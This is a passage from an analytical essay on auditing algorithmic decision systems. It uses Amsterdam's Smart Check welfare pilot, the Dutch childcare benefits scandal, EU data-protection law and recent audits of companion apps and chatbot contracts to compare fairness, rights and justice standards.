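Dutch applicants could also complain, because even under the original model a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Reweighting substantially widened this gap in precision. A better model can sometimes reduce several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

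Someone who gives priority to the worst off would also ask whether the reweighting had helped anyone. The city could equalise the burden by wrongly flagging more Western applicants, which would be levelling down. An auditor would therefore need the number of wrongful flags in each group before and after the reweighting, as well as the ratio between groups.

The handbook's distinction between punitive and assistive interventions also fits Smart Check imperfectly. The city presented the tool partly as protection, because people who receive benefits by mistake may have to repay them and fall into debt. If that harm is serious, missed errors matter as well as wrongful flags. The city was still right to put wrongful flags first, because a home visit is hard to see as help. But its metric doesn't count missed errors, which can lead to the debt the city hoped to prevent.

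Amsterdam abandoned the model and kept a process that its own tests had shown to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city in effect demanded proof that the model was fair but gave its caseworkers the benefit of the doubt. Equal concern for applicants would require testing both. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

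### The combined groups that nobody tested

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality could leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to migrant women in particular postal codes. The handbook recommends forming groups from combinations of attributes. Yet each of the eight comparisons the city shared with Lighthouse Reports used a single attribute: gender, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood, part-time parenthood or one of three age limits.

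The omission matters because women and parents both did worse on some measures. A mother with a foreign nationality might have faced both disadvantages, or the reweighting might have offset them. In Rotterdam, reporters could run the city's model themselves on anonymised data (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), so they could examine combined profiles. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the Rotterdam algorithm targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

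Amsterdam could have run the same kind of test on its larger collection of past applications. The pilot had too few applicants to test most combinations of characteristics. If a fifth of them had a non-Western nationality, half of those were women, and a fifth of those women were single parents, the pilot would have included about 32 single mothers with a non-Western nationality.

### Suspicion of welfare applicants as a group

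Even with equal error rates, the city would still screen people for possible wrongdoing because they ask for help. Welfare applicants plausibly form a social group in Young's sense, because their status shapes how officials see them. In 1984 a neighbour who worked at the social service's local office secretly recorded a male friend's visits to Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three. The welfare office cut her benefits, assuming he might be supporting her, and she had to go to court to get them back. Until 2007 Amsterdam sent someone to every applicant's home. It also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors.

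An auditor who followed Young would ask why the city looks so hard for overpayments, and whether it looks as hard for people who receive less than they are due. De Zwart similarly asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Advocates for recipients also wanted attention to the rising cost of living and to recipients' duty to document every change in their lives. The city does not control all of this. A spokesperson said that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish", so under Young's model much of the responsibility would belong to the national legislature.

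A defender could reply that any benefit with conditions requires some checking, and that Smart Check was meant to check fewer people. This is a good argument for the aim, because a tool that spared hundreds of people a needless investigation would have reduced the suspicion they live under, even without changing the welfare rules. The argument is much weaker if the pilot investigated more people, as Lighthouse Reports found.

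The structural account also casts doubt on the measurements. An auditor counts a flag as wrong only if staff later decide that the application did not need investigating. Suppose the model wrongly flags 50 Dutch and 50 non-Dutch applicants. If staff clear all the Dutch applicants but only 35 of the others, because foreign documents make staff suspicious, the auditor will record 50 wrongful flags for Dutch applicants and 35 for non-Dutch applicants. The auditor will then conclude that the model is biased against Dutch people, when the bias came from the staff and was against non-Dutch people.

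Lighthouse Reports warns that caseworkers may have been more likely to wrongly label non-Dutch people as worth investigating. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but it could account for some of the apparent bias against Dutch nationals, both among caseworkers and in the pilot. In an internal city note held by Stadsarchief Amsterdam, an official writes that two studies had confirmed racism and discrimination within the city's organisation. The handbook's decision tree includes the question "Do you trust the labels?", and answering no rules out all error-based metrics. Amsterdam could have tested its labels by giving different investigators the same files with only the nationality changed.

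### What the Participation Council objected to

Benefit recipients had a formal voice through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalls that members wanted to know whether it would help or harm them. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

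Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the council had three main concerns. It argued that treating year of birth and similar variables as signs of risk was discriminatory. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, noting in its letter that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

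The city met the first concern by removing age and reducing the number of variables. It gave a weaker answer to the second, the council's objection to processing everybody's data to catch a few people. The city took extra care to show that it used data responsibly, and it argued in its register entry that a more accurate model would be more proportionate because it would cause fewer needless investigations. But better accuracy would not change how many applicants the model scored.

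The city was far more transparent than most. It published a description of the model and later released several versions of it. Democratic control was weaker, because elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. One councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would have agreed, saying there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Its members might reply that they had experience of that system. They could change the tool's design but could not stop it, and Young's account of domination is about this kind of power. The city went ahead with the approval of its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, but without the approval of the people the project would investigate.

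Amsterdam discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. A newer advisory council on the law that governs welfare reserves at least six of its twelve seats for clients or their organisations, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025).

### Necessity and fair balance

The council's word "disproportionate" is also a legal claim. Smart Check clearly affected people's private lives, since it scored them on their finances and housing. Paying benefits only to those entitled to them was a legitimate aim. Gemeente Amsterdam (2022) describes applicants' legal duty to supply relevant information and the city's duty to check that benefits are lawful. Those general duties might not be a clear enough legal basis for automated scoring, but Smart Check would probably have passed the early steps of the proportionality test.

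Smart Check also avoided SyRI's main fault, secrecy, because its model was open to inspection. According to the register entry, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

Necessity is a harder test because caseworkers already screened applications, which was less intrusive, and they had much of the same information. If the model sent more people to investigators without finding a larger share of problem applications, it intruded further without a matching gain. On the Lighthouse figures, it should therefore fail. If the city is right that false positives fell, the model might be the less intrusive option, and the result could change.

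The same comparison affects the final balance. Caseworkers would catch some welfare fraud anyway, so the city could count only what it would lose by keeping them, not the whole cost of fraud. If that loss is light (1 on Alexy's scale) and the interference with privacy is moderate (2), his formula gives 2/1 = 2, and privacy prevails.

The city already accepted this kind of reasoning in other areas. Its 2022 rules allow officials to research benefit recipients online only if the benefit records leave doubt and online sources clearly add something. A similar rule for Smart Check would have required evidence of added value before the city scored every new application. De Zwart reached a similar conclusion in November 2023, when he advised the city to stop because it had not shown enough need for the tool to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

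Any discrimination claim by women in the pilot would probably be for indirect discrimination, because Smart Check did not use gender. If a court considered the 22 percent gap large and reliable enough, the city would struggle to justify a model that worked no better than its caseworkers.

### The verdicts side by side

An asterisk marks a verdict reached by applying the standard to the facts above. The other verdicts come from the people or organisations named.

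| Standard | Evidence it needs | First model | Pilot | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal burden of wrongful flags | Wrongful flags in each group, with reliable labels | Fails: biased against non-Dutch people and men (city, Lighthouse Reports) | Biased against women and Dutch people (Lighthouse Reports); inconclusive (city) | Near-equal shares in a larger trial, with checks on the labels |
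| Structural injustice | How the system treats applicants as a group, and who can change or stop it | Fails: it extended suspicion, and recipients could not refuse it* | Fails more clearly if investigations rose* | Far fewer investigations, and real power for recipients over the scheme |
| Intersectionality | Errors for combined groups, such as migrant mothers | Not cleared: no combined results* | Not cleared: same gap, and too few people in most combinations* | Combined tests on more applications |
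| Fundamental rights | Intrusion and benefit compared with caseworkers | Disproportionate (Participation Council); undecided, since the promised gain was untested in live use* | Need not shown (de Zwart); fails necessity on the Lighthouse figures* | Proof that it finds as many problem applications with fewer investigations |

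## Where the standards conflict and how researchers combine them

Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot did not clearly meet any of the standards, so the city could stop it without deciding which standard mattered most. In other cases, applying two standards leads to opposite decisions about the same system. An auditor who wants to combine the standards first has to understand what the conflict is about.

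### Persons and groups

A right belongs to a person, while fairness metrics and structural accounts compare groups. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 60 on a test, and far more men than women reach that score. To even out the admission rates, it lowers the cutoff for women to 52. It now admits a woman with 55 and turns down a man with 58. He can object that the college has treated him only as a member of a group, and that the high admission rate for other men doesn't help him. His objection relies on the idea that a system should treat similar individuals similarly, which *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls "personal fairness" and lists among several ideas of fairness that can conflict.

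Smart Check raises the same issue. Amsterdam weighted past cases differently depending on nationality, so the new model probably flagged some Western applicants whom the original would not have flagged. Those applicants could complain that the city had treated them worse because of their nationality.

The college has a good reply if the test underrates women. If it scores them 8 points too low, the woman with 55 should have scored 63 and is better qualified than the man with 58. Likewise, Black and white patients with the same score from the hospital algorithm were not similar, because the Black patients were sicker. Researchers had to compare groups to learn which individuals were alike, since they could not have discovered this by looking at two patients.

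People also need statistics about groups to enforce their own rights. A rejected applicant rarely knows how an algorithm treated everybody else. Under EU law, a gap between groups can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Courts can also find discrimination without an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination, although no rejected applicant had come forward.

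Personal claims and group figures are compatible as long as auditors use the figures as evidence of how a system treats people. They conflict when an organisation puts new burdens on individuals just to improve a ratio. An auditor can check for this by counting the people a correction made worse off and finding out whether the system had judged them accurately before.

### Limits and totals

A right limits what an institution may do to people, even for a good cause. Someone who gives priority to the worst off cares more about the result. Hans de Zwart's suggestion that Amsterdam look for residents who are owed benefits but have not applied shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a city could find 4,000 such people by scanning every resident's bank transactions. The poorest households would gain hundreds of euros a month, and most other residents would never notice the scan. If a court stopped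 the scan as disproportionate, those households would go without the money because of a right that mostly protects people who do not need it.

Rawls would not have accepted this argument as it stands. *Fairness in AI systems development* (Westerstrand, 2025) points out that Rawls ranked his principles, so a society may not trade away basic liberties to benefit its least advantaged members. On this point, he is closer to the rights lawyers than to someone who only maximises the position of the worst off. His list of basic liberties includes freedom of thought, political liberties and the integrity of the person, but not privacy. The list is not exhaustive, and a Rawlsian could still object that the scan threatens a liberty on it, since bank records show, for instance, who donates to a mosque or pays dues to a political party.

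Defenders of the limit can also argue that it protects poor people more than anyone. The Dutch government used SyRI only in "problem districts", and a later city government could use the same bank data to look for fraud. This is a strong argument against holding the data, though it depends on a prediction about what the city would do.

The law also leaves room for balancing. The EU Charter recognises a right to social assistance as well as a right to data protection, so a court would have to weigh poor people's interest in receiving benefits against their interest in privacy. Its decision would depend largely on whether the city could find nearly as many people by less intrusive means. If the city could not, a ruling in favour of privacy would leave some people without money they were owed in order to protect other people's privacy, even if the ruling was right.

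### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Philosophers call a theory of justice ideal if it describes a just society in which everyone follows the rules. Rawls started with ideal theory because he thought we need to know what justice requires before we can deal with injustice. In "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005), Charles Mills objected that this approach leaves out slavery, colonial conquest and the subordination of women, which shaped actual societies. He argued that theorists who set these aside lack the concepts to analyse them. He thought the omission was no accident, since it suits people who have gained from past injustice.

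*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton, 2020) applies this critique to fairness metrics. Developers often choose a feature they would expect in a just world, such as equal approval rates, then measure how far a system departs from it and try to close the gap. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that this method can miss injustices that do not appear as a gap, can lead to harmful remedies, and does not identify who is responsible for acting. In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023), Rakova and Dobbe cite a related criticism by Davis and colleagues, who use the term "algorithmic idealism" for computation based on the assumption that society is already a meritocracy.

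Moving one part of a system closer to the ideal can make the whole less just. Suppose teachers mark girls 5 points too low in science, and a university's admissions software adds 5 points to girls' marks. In a just world, neither would happen. An auditor who compares the software with that world will find a 5-point bias in favour of girls and tell the university to remove it. If the university does so, it will judge girls on marks that are 5 points too low.

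But the example also shows that auditors need some ideal, because without one they could not say that the teachers' marks were too low. The philosopher A. John Simmons, defending Rawls, argued that reformers without an ideal to aim for may choose an improvement that later blocks a bigger one. Mills also kept a role for ideals, and in later work he tried to adapt Rawls's method to produce principles for correcting racial injustice.

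Both sides can therefore use an ideal to recognise an injustice, but not every step towards the ideal is an improvement. To judge whether a step is an improvement, an auditor can compare the system with the available alternatives and examine the effects on people. Amsterdam partly did this when it tested its caseworkers too.

### Universal and situated standards

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac use the term "coloniality" for colonial patterns of power that survive after colonial rule ends. They find such patterns in low-paid data labelling and in how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections before using them in richer countries. Audits can repeat this pattern if experts in Europe or America set the rules for what counts as a failure and people elsewhere only supply the data.

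Under Research ICT Africa's *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, policymakers begin from Africa's own history, political systems and ways of knowing instead of copying rules made for rich economies. Pria Chetty and Araba Sey developed the framework as nine connected inquiries, whose subjects include structural inequality, data justice, democratic governance and the environment. Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings* presents eighteen papers that apply it to topics such as biometric identification and a proposed collection of Kenyan language data. Other researchers draw on relational ideas, which centre on people's ties to one another. The Alan Turing Institute's *Widening approaches to data justice research and practice* includes Black feminist thought and the African philosophy of ubuntu among these ideas.

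These approaches can change what an auditor looks for. A foreign company might train speech recognition on recordings from a small language community and make a product that works as well in that language as in English. An auditor who compared only error rates would pass it. An auditor who started from the community's position would also ask who controls the recordings, who profits from them and whether the speakers wanted the product.

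The best argument for universal standards is that local ones can also serve the powerful. A government might defend surveilling gay people as respect for local tradition, and local leaders might agree. The people under surveillance then need a standard that their own community cannot overrule. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) takes a human rights approach to investigations, while acknowledging that AI ethics is also valuable. It also includes advice for community organisations that work directly with the people affected.

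The two positions overlap. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, protects individuals and gives peoples collective rights, such as a right to development. Research ICT Africa's framework itself includes human rights. An auditor can hold that everyone has certain rights and still rely on local knowledge to understand what would violate them. Some cases are still hard, though. If most of the language community refuses to share its recordings but some speakers want to sell theirs, somebody has to decide whether the community or the individual has the final say.

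### Testing for discrimination without the data

Several of these conflicts arise in routine auditing. To find out whether a bank's algorithm discriminates by ethnicity, health or religion, an auditor usually has to know these things about the applicants. Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in EU or national law. It also covers political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation and genetic data. Sex and age are not on the list, so auditors can test for bias on those grounds much more easily.

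People have good reasons for this caution. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion, and the German occupiers later used them to find Jews. Someone who refuses to tell a bank their religion may be thinking of what a future owner of the data could do with it.

But without the data, the right to equal treatment may be impossible to enforce. Auditors sometimes guess ethnicity from names or addresses, which can hide much of the unequal treatment. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from an ethnic minority. It rejects 40 percent of the minority applicants and 20 percent of the others. An auditor guesses each applicant's group correctly 80 percent of the time.

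| | Guessed to be minority | Guessed to be majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actual minority applicants | 80 | 20 |
| Actual majority applicants | 180 | 720 |
| Rejected | 32 + 36 = 68 | 8 + 144 = 152 |
| Rejection rate | 68/260, about 26% | 152/740, about 21% |

Guessing who belongs to a minority group can make a 20-point gap look smaller than 6 points, because most of the people assigned to the group actually belong to the majority. The problem gets worse as the minority gets smaller. Guessing doesn't avoid the privacy issue either, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the prohibition on processing sensitive data also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly.

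Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data only when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded with a joint opinion in January 2026. According to Mondaq, they supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but warned against lowering the protection of fundamental rights. National Law Review reports that they wanted to keep the strict necessity test and have the law clearly define the scope of the permission.

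The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and put the wider permission in a new Article 4a. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes it as a legal basis for using sensitive data "when strictly necessary" to find and reduce bias, so the authorities seem to have got much of what they asked for. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions for providers of high-risk systems. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must limit its re-use, keep it secure and delete it once the bias has been corrected. DLA Piper notes that all of these safeguards must be in place together.

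Article 4a works much like a proportionality test that lawmakers have carried out in advance. The aim is legitimate, the company has to try less intrusive methods first, and the safeguards limit the burden on individuals. This is a reasonable compromise between two rights, but it leaves auditors with three difficulties.

Companies are allowed to test for bias, but providers' duty to examine their data for it is among the high-risk rules that the amendments delayed to December 2027. Until then, a company that doesn't want to know whether its system is biased can often choose not to collect the data needed to test it.

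The permission is also limited to providers and deployers. Journalists and university labs that audit a system without the company's cooperation are the best placed to do so independently, but they are usually neither, so they still need consent or another exception under the GDPR.

Finally, deleting the dataset protects the people in it but can stop anyone from repeating the test. A company could keep its code and the totals for each group so that a second auditor could check the arithmetic, but that auditor still couldn't combine attributes in a new way, for example to look at women of one religion.

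An auditor can often begin without real people's sensitive data. Matched pairs of invented applications, like those in the résumé studies, will show whether a system reacts to a name or a mention of a disability. If the system treats both applications in each pair equally, a neutral rule may still disadvantage real applicants, and the auditor could then more easily justify running a voluntary survey or relying on Article 4a.

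The GDPR may change as well. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on a separate proposal, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. Auditors who use coded records would then usually still have to follow the GDPR.

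### An audit built on three kinds of justice

Rakova and Dobbe take a combined standard from the environmental justice movement, which has long fought over who has to live near toxic waste. They want audits to cover three kinds of justice: distributive (how environmental risks are shared), recognitional (whether institutions recognise the different people and experiences in an affected community) and procedural (whether people have a chance to take part in the decisions). They also want audits to treat an AI system as part of a larger system that includes society, nature and physical infrastructure.

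Their framework is a grid of questions for auditors. Some concern material effects, such as those of mining, data centres and electronic waste on the places involved. Others concern identity and knowledge, such as whose knowledge counts as data and whether a system affects a community's attachment to its land. A third set covers animals and habitats. The researchers consider the usual environmental measure, the carbon footprint, too narrow because it leaves out things like water pollution and land use.

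Suppose a company plans a data centre in a dry region. It offers every household in the nearest town enough money to cover higher water bills, which may settle the distributive complaint. If the company ignores the river's religious importance to some residents, the project fails on recognition. If the town council signed the contract in secret, the project fails on procedure. An auditor who measured only costs and benefits would miss both failures.

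Rakova and Dobbe quote a description of environmental justice as a form of pluralism that includes several necessary kinds of justice "rather than privileging only one". This explains why an audit should include all three, but not what to do when they conflict. The town might hold an open vote and accept the data centre, while a village downstream, which had no vote, loses its water. The distribution is then unfair to the village, even though the procedure was fair to the town. Giving the village a vote too would require someone to decide how far downstream the electorate extends.

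The paper suggests handling such disagreements through "deliberative mapping", which researchers have used to consider how Britain should dispose of its radioactive waste. Specialists and citizens score and discuss the options. The organisers can then report where the participants differ and how much the result depends on each assumption, without having to settle on one recommendation. This suits a hard public decision, but it would be slow and expensive for a company that updates its software every week. The paper does not test its framework on a system, so there is no evidence yet of what such an audit would find.

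In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Pyle and colleagues (2026) use a similar combination, drawn from workplace research, to weigh design changes that participants suggested. They also include distributive and procedural justice, but their third kind is interactional justice, which concerns whether people were treated and represented fairly. A manager or a piece of software can reject someone for a good reason, after a proper process, and still humiliate them.

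### The Dublin lab and what its audits apply

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has the most direct plan to combine the standards. Abeba Birhane founded and leads the lab, and was lead author of the definition of auditing that requires "articulated expectations". In June 2025 the European AI & Society Fund gave the lab €199,978 for an audit framework that would combine computational methods, theories of justice and existing regulation (ADAPT Centre, *AI Accountability Lab Awarded €199,978 Grant to Advance Justice-Oriented AI Auditing*, 2025). Such plans are less common than one might expect, as only 44 percent of the proposals to the same funding call mentioned a legal framework (European AI & Society Fund, *How ready are social and tech justice organisations*).

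The AI Accountability Lab does not appear to have published the framework yet. In November 2026 the lab's *Our Work* still listed it as a current project, and it was not among the lab's recent publications. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for Proposals* (2024) required grantees to finish their activities by December 2026, so the framework may appear soon. In its short description, the lab promises to protect the interests of "the most marginalised in society" and to build on their values and knowledge. This suggests that the lab gives priority to the worst off and prefers situated standards. The description does not specify what happens if marginalised groups disagree with one another, or if helping them conflicts with a right.

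Two audits that the lab published in 2026 show more clearly which standards it uses in practice. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five popular apps that offer simulated friends or partners: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In each app, one researcher followed a script for signing up, using the free features, subscribing and cancelling. Two others independently annotated the recordings of the later rounds. The team made 575 annotations, including 276 of "dark patterns" and 171 of features that present the software as human.

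The main standard was the user's welfare. The researchers counted a design as a dark pattern if it manipulates people's choices or information in ways that benefit the company and harm the user, whether or not anyone intended this. For example, Nomi's character begged a tester to stay when they said they were leaving, and Linky put its daily rewards on the page that sells subscriptions. The annotators disagreed on 12 percent of the cases in the open category for other dark patterns, compared with an average of 6 percent. They could not always agree, for instance, on when an ordinary advertisement becomes manipulation. An auditor using this definition still has to judge whether a design harms the user.

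They also recorded stereotypes, and found that Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others. A follower of Young might call this cultural imperialism, because the app gives whiteness a higher value. Without using a theory of oppression, Rauh and colleagues call it racism. In their policy recommendations, they use law to argue that the apps' privacy policies fail to meet the GDPR's requirements, that the apps' terms are unfair to consumers, and that some manipulative designs might fall under the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation. They left it to later research to compare how the apps treat different groups of users.

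The other audit, *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), analysed the contract terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. Pairs of annotators answered 59 questions about each service. All six contracts made the user solely responsible for outputs, even though the company controls the model. They also gave no assurance of quality and let the company change the service without notice.

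The standard here was EU consumer law, under which a contract term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a "significant imbalance" to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues conclude that several of the terms are potentially unfair. They are firmer about DeepSeek's clause applying only Chinese law to European users, which they say also affects the fundamental right to consumer protection. Calling this a fundamental right may be too strong, since the EU Charter presents consumer protection as an aim for EU policies rather than a right that individuals can enforce in court.

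This test differs from the fairness metrics because it compares a company with its customer. The terms could be unfair even if all users got the same ones. The test also overlaps with Young's idea of domination, since the providers can change their services at will. The paper describes an imbalance of power but bases its conclusion on the law.

Both audits therefore rely mainly on user welfare and existing law. Their attention to manipulation, stereotypes and power fits the lab's interest in justice, but neither applies a theory of distributive justice or ranks the standards. This approach makes sense for researchers who want regulators to act. Italy's data protection authority has already fined Replika's maker €5 million, and Rauh and colleagues found similar privacy problems in other apps. The approach is weaker on harms that no current law covers, and the unpublished framework could add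 most there.

### Floors, rankings and separate verdicts

Researchers who want to use several standards can organise them in three main ways. The search for unclaimed benefits shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the city considers three designs, and its lawyers are right about how a court would judge each one.

| Design | People found who are owed benefits | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|
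| A: check only residents who ask | 500 | None without consent |
| B: check everyone's tax and benefit records, with a right to opt out | 3,000 | An interference, but a justified one |
| C: check everyone's bank transactions as well | 4,000 | A disproportionate interference |

One way to combine the standards is to treat rights as a minimum and pursue justice above it. The city rules out C and then chooses B over A because B helps more poor people. Prabhakaran and colleagues support something like this when they describe respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient. Westerstrand treats the AI Act similarly, arguing that developers need to go beyond compliance because the Act gives limited support to basic liberties, equal opportunity and the least advantaged. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* uses the same structure but makes algorithmic fairness the necessary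 condition.

This method misses the 1,000 people whom only C would find. It also ignores differences above the minimum, so once B is lawful, A's better privacy protection no longer counts. In practice, the larger loss may be that everything above the minimum becomes optional. A company can be taken to court for violating a right, but it can usually ignore a finding that it should have done more for the poor.

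Another way to combine the standards is to rank them and let a lower one count only when the options satisfy the higher ones equally well. If privacy comes first, the city chooses A and leaves 2,500 people without help to avoid an interference that a court would have allowed. If the worst off come first, it chooses C. Even a small difference on a higher standard outweighs a large one on a lower standard. Rawls limited this problem by giving priority only to a short list of basic liberties and only in reasonably favourable conditions. An auditor who adds exceptions for small interferences makes the ranking more sensible, but is then balancing the standards again.

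The auditor can instead report each standard's verdict separately. For Smart Check, to which four standards were applied, the auditor would report that A is best for privacy, C finds the most people and B is the most effective lawful choice. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* proposes a modest version of this approach, adding a test of power to the usual fairness measures. Separate verdicts show readers where the standards disagree and which facts would change each conclusion. They are also the easiest to defend when the auditor has no authority to choose between standards.

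The weakness of separate verdicts is that the city still has to pick a design and can quote whichever verdict suits it. An auditor can make this harder by asking the city to name its standard before it sees the results, and to publish its reasons if it later changes its mind. Separate verdicts also take more time and expertise, so a small organisation might get one careful verdict or four superficial ones for the same money. For an independent auditor, the best compromise is probably to mark clearly unlawful designs as ruled out and report the remaining verdicts side by side. The city would then have to explain its choice between A and B to residents.

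## What each standard requires after a failure is found

An auditor who judges one system by several standards will often have to recommend several repairs, because the right repair depends on why the system fails. Suppose a benefits office uses a fraud tool that wrongly suspends payments to 8 percent of migrant families and 4 percent of other families. Under a distributive standard, the failure is the unequal burden. The office can repair it by moving the tool's threshold, training the tool to predict something else or changing how investigations are allocated. The repair has succeeded if the two groups' rates of wrongful suspension are close enough the next year.

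If suspending a family's payments violated its rights, the office has to end the interference, and the family is entitled to an effective remedy under Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Some authority must be able to examine the complaint and provide redress, for instance by restoring the payments and awarding compensation. Lower error rates do not satisfy this duty, since each wronged family has its own claim and later improvements do not help a family that lost its income last year.

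An auditor who finds oppression will ask what allowed the office to treat migrant families this way, and whether anything would stop it from doing so again. The remedy may be a transfer of power, such as giving claimants a veto over the rules for choosing whom to investigate. It may also be reparation to the group, or withdrawing the tool. Under Young's social connection model, parliament and the tool's supplier may share responsibility for the remedy.

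One repair can also undermine another. The office could equalise the burden by wrongly suspending payments to 8 percent of all families, but it would then owe remedies to many more of them.

### What usually follows an incident

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied what people and organisations did after 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. They developed ten categories of response from a sample of 200 incidents, then used GPT-4 Turbo to classify all 1,060. An incident could fall into several categories.

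| Goal | Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| | Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Attribution | Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| | Legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
| Remedy | Fine, prosecution, ban or dismissal | 114 | 10.8% |
| | Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Reform | Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% |
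| | Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| | Change to law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
| | Permanent discontinuation | 47 | 4.4% |

Overall, 54 percent of incidents led to some acknowledgment and 47 percent to some attribution of responsibility, but only 15 percent led to a remedy and 28 percent to reform. (The paper is inconsistent about whether removals count as remedy or reform. The 28 percent must include them, because the other three reforms add up to less than 23 percent.)

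Companies were more likely to change a system than to pay the people it had harmed. Public statements followed about half of the incidents and included denials as well as apologies. After a crash involving its driving software, for example, Tesla published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Affected people mostly appeared as protesters or claimants, and the researchers recorded no incident in which those people helped redesign the system or change policy. An auditor who followed Young would look first for repairs that affected people had helped to make.

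The figures are rough because the repository relies mostly on news reports, which miss private settlements and unannounced fixes. GPT-4 Turbo's classifications of the responses were 87 percent accurate when checked against human coders, so the smallest percentages are the least certain. Xiao and colleagues also define harm as a setback to interests, which can happen without anyone being wronged. The share of valid claims that led to compensation could therefore be higher or lower than the 6 percent of incidents that did.

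### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The largest attempt to repair such a failure is under way in the Netherlands. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefits and demanded the money back. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how mistakes as small as a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own contribution could leave a family owing a large sum at once. The authority had to fund its fraud operation with the money it recovered, which gave it a reason to recover as much as possible whether or not the accusations were right.

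In 2013 the authority introduced a "risk classification model", which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The model also included a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it worked without a programmer's instructions. The authority suspended payments to parents whom the system selected and required more evidence from them, but often refused to explain what was missing. The civil servants handling these cases could not see what had produced a score.

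Families lost their homes and jobs because of the debts, and some parents separated. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), but that figure does not show how many removals the debts caused. The government told the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal) that more than 69,000 parents later applied for compensation. About 44,000 received it.

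In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's processing of applicants' nationality, including in the risk model, was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Drawing on the regulator's investigation, Amnesty International called the use of nationality racial profiling. It also described the discrimination as intersectional, because harsh repayment rules hit poorer families hardest, and these families often belonged to an ethnic minority.

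Outcome data supported the finding. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). In May 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority, based mainly on evidence about a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

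A purely distributive repair would have removed nationality from the model and equalised the rate of wrongful selections between groups. This would have spread the harm more equally, but families would still have faced ruin over a missing signature. The recoveries had also begun years before the model existed, and Amnesty International presents the model as a small part of the scandal. The repayment rules and the incentive to recover money needed repair as much as the algorithm did.

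### Compensation and its delays

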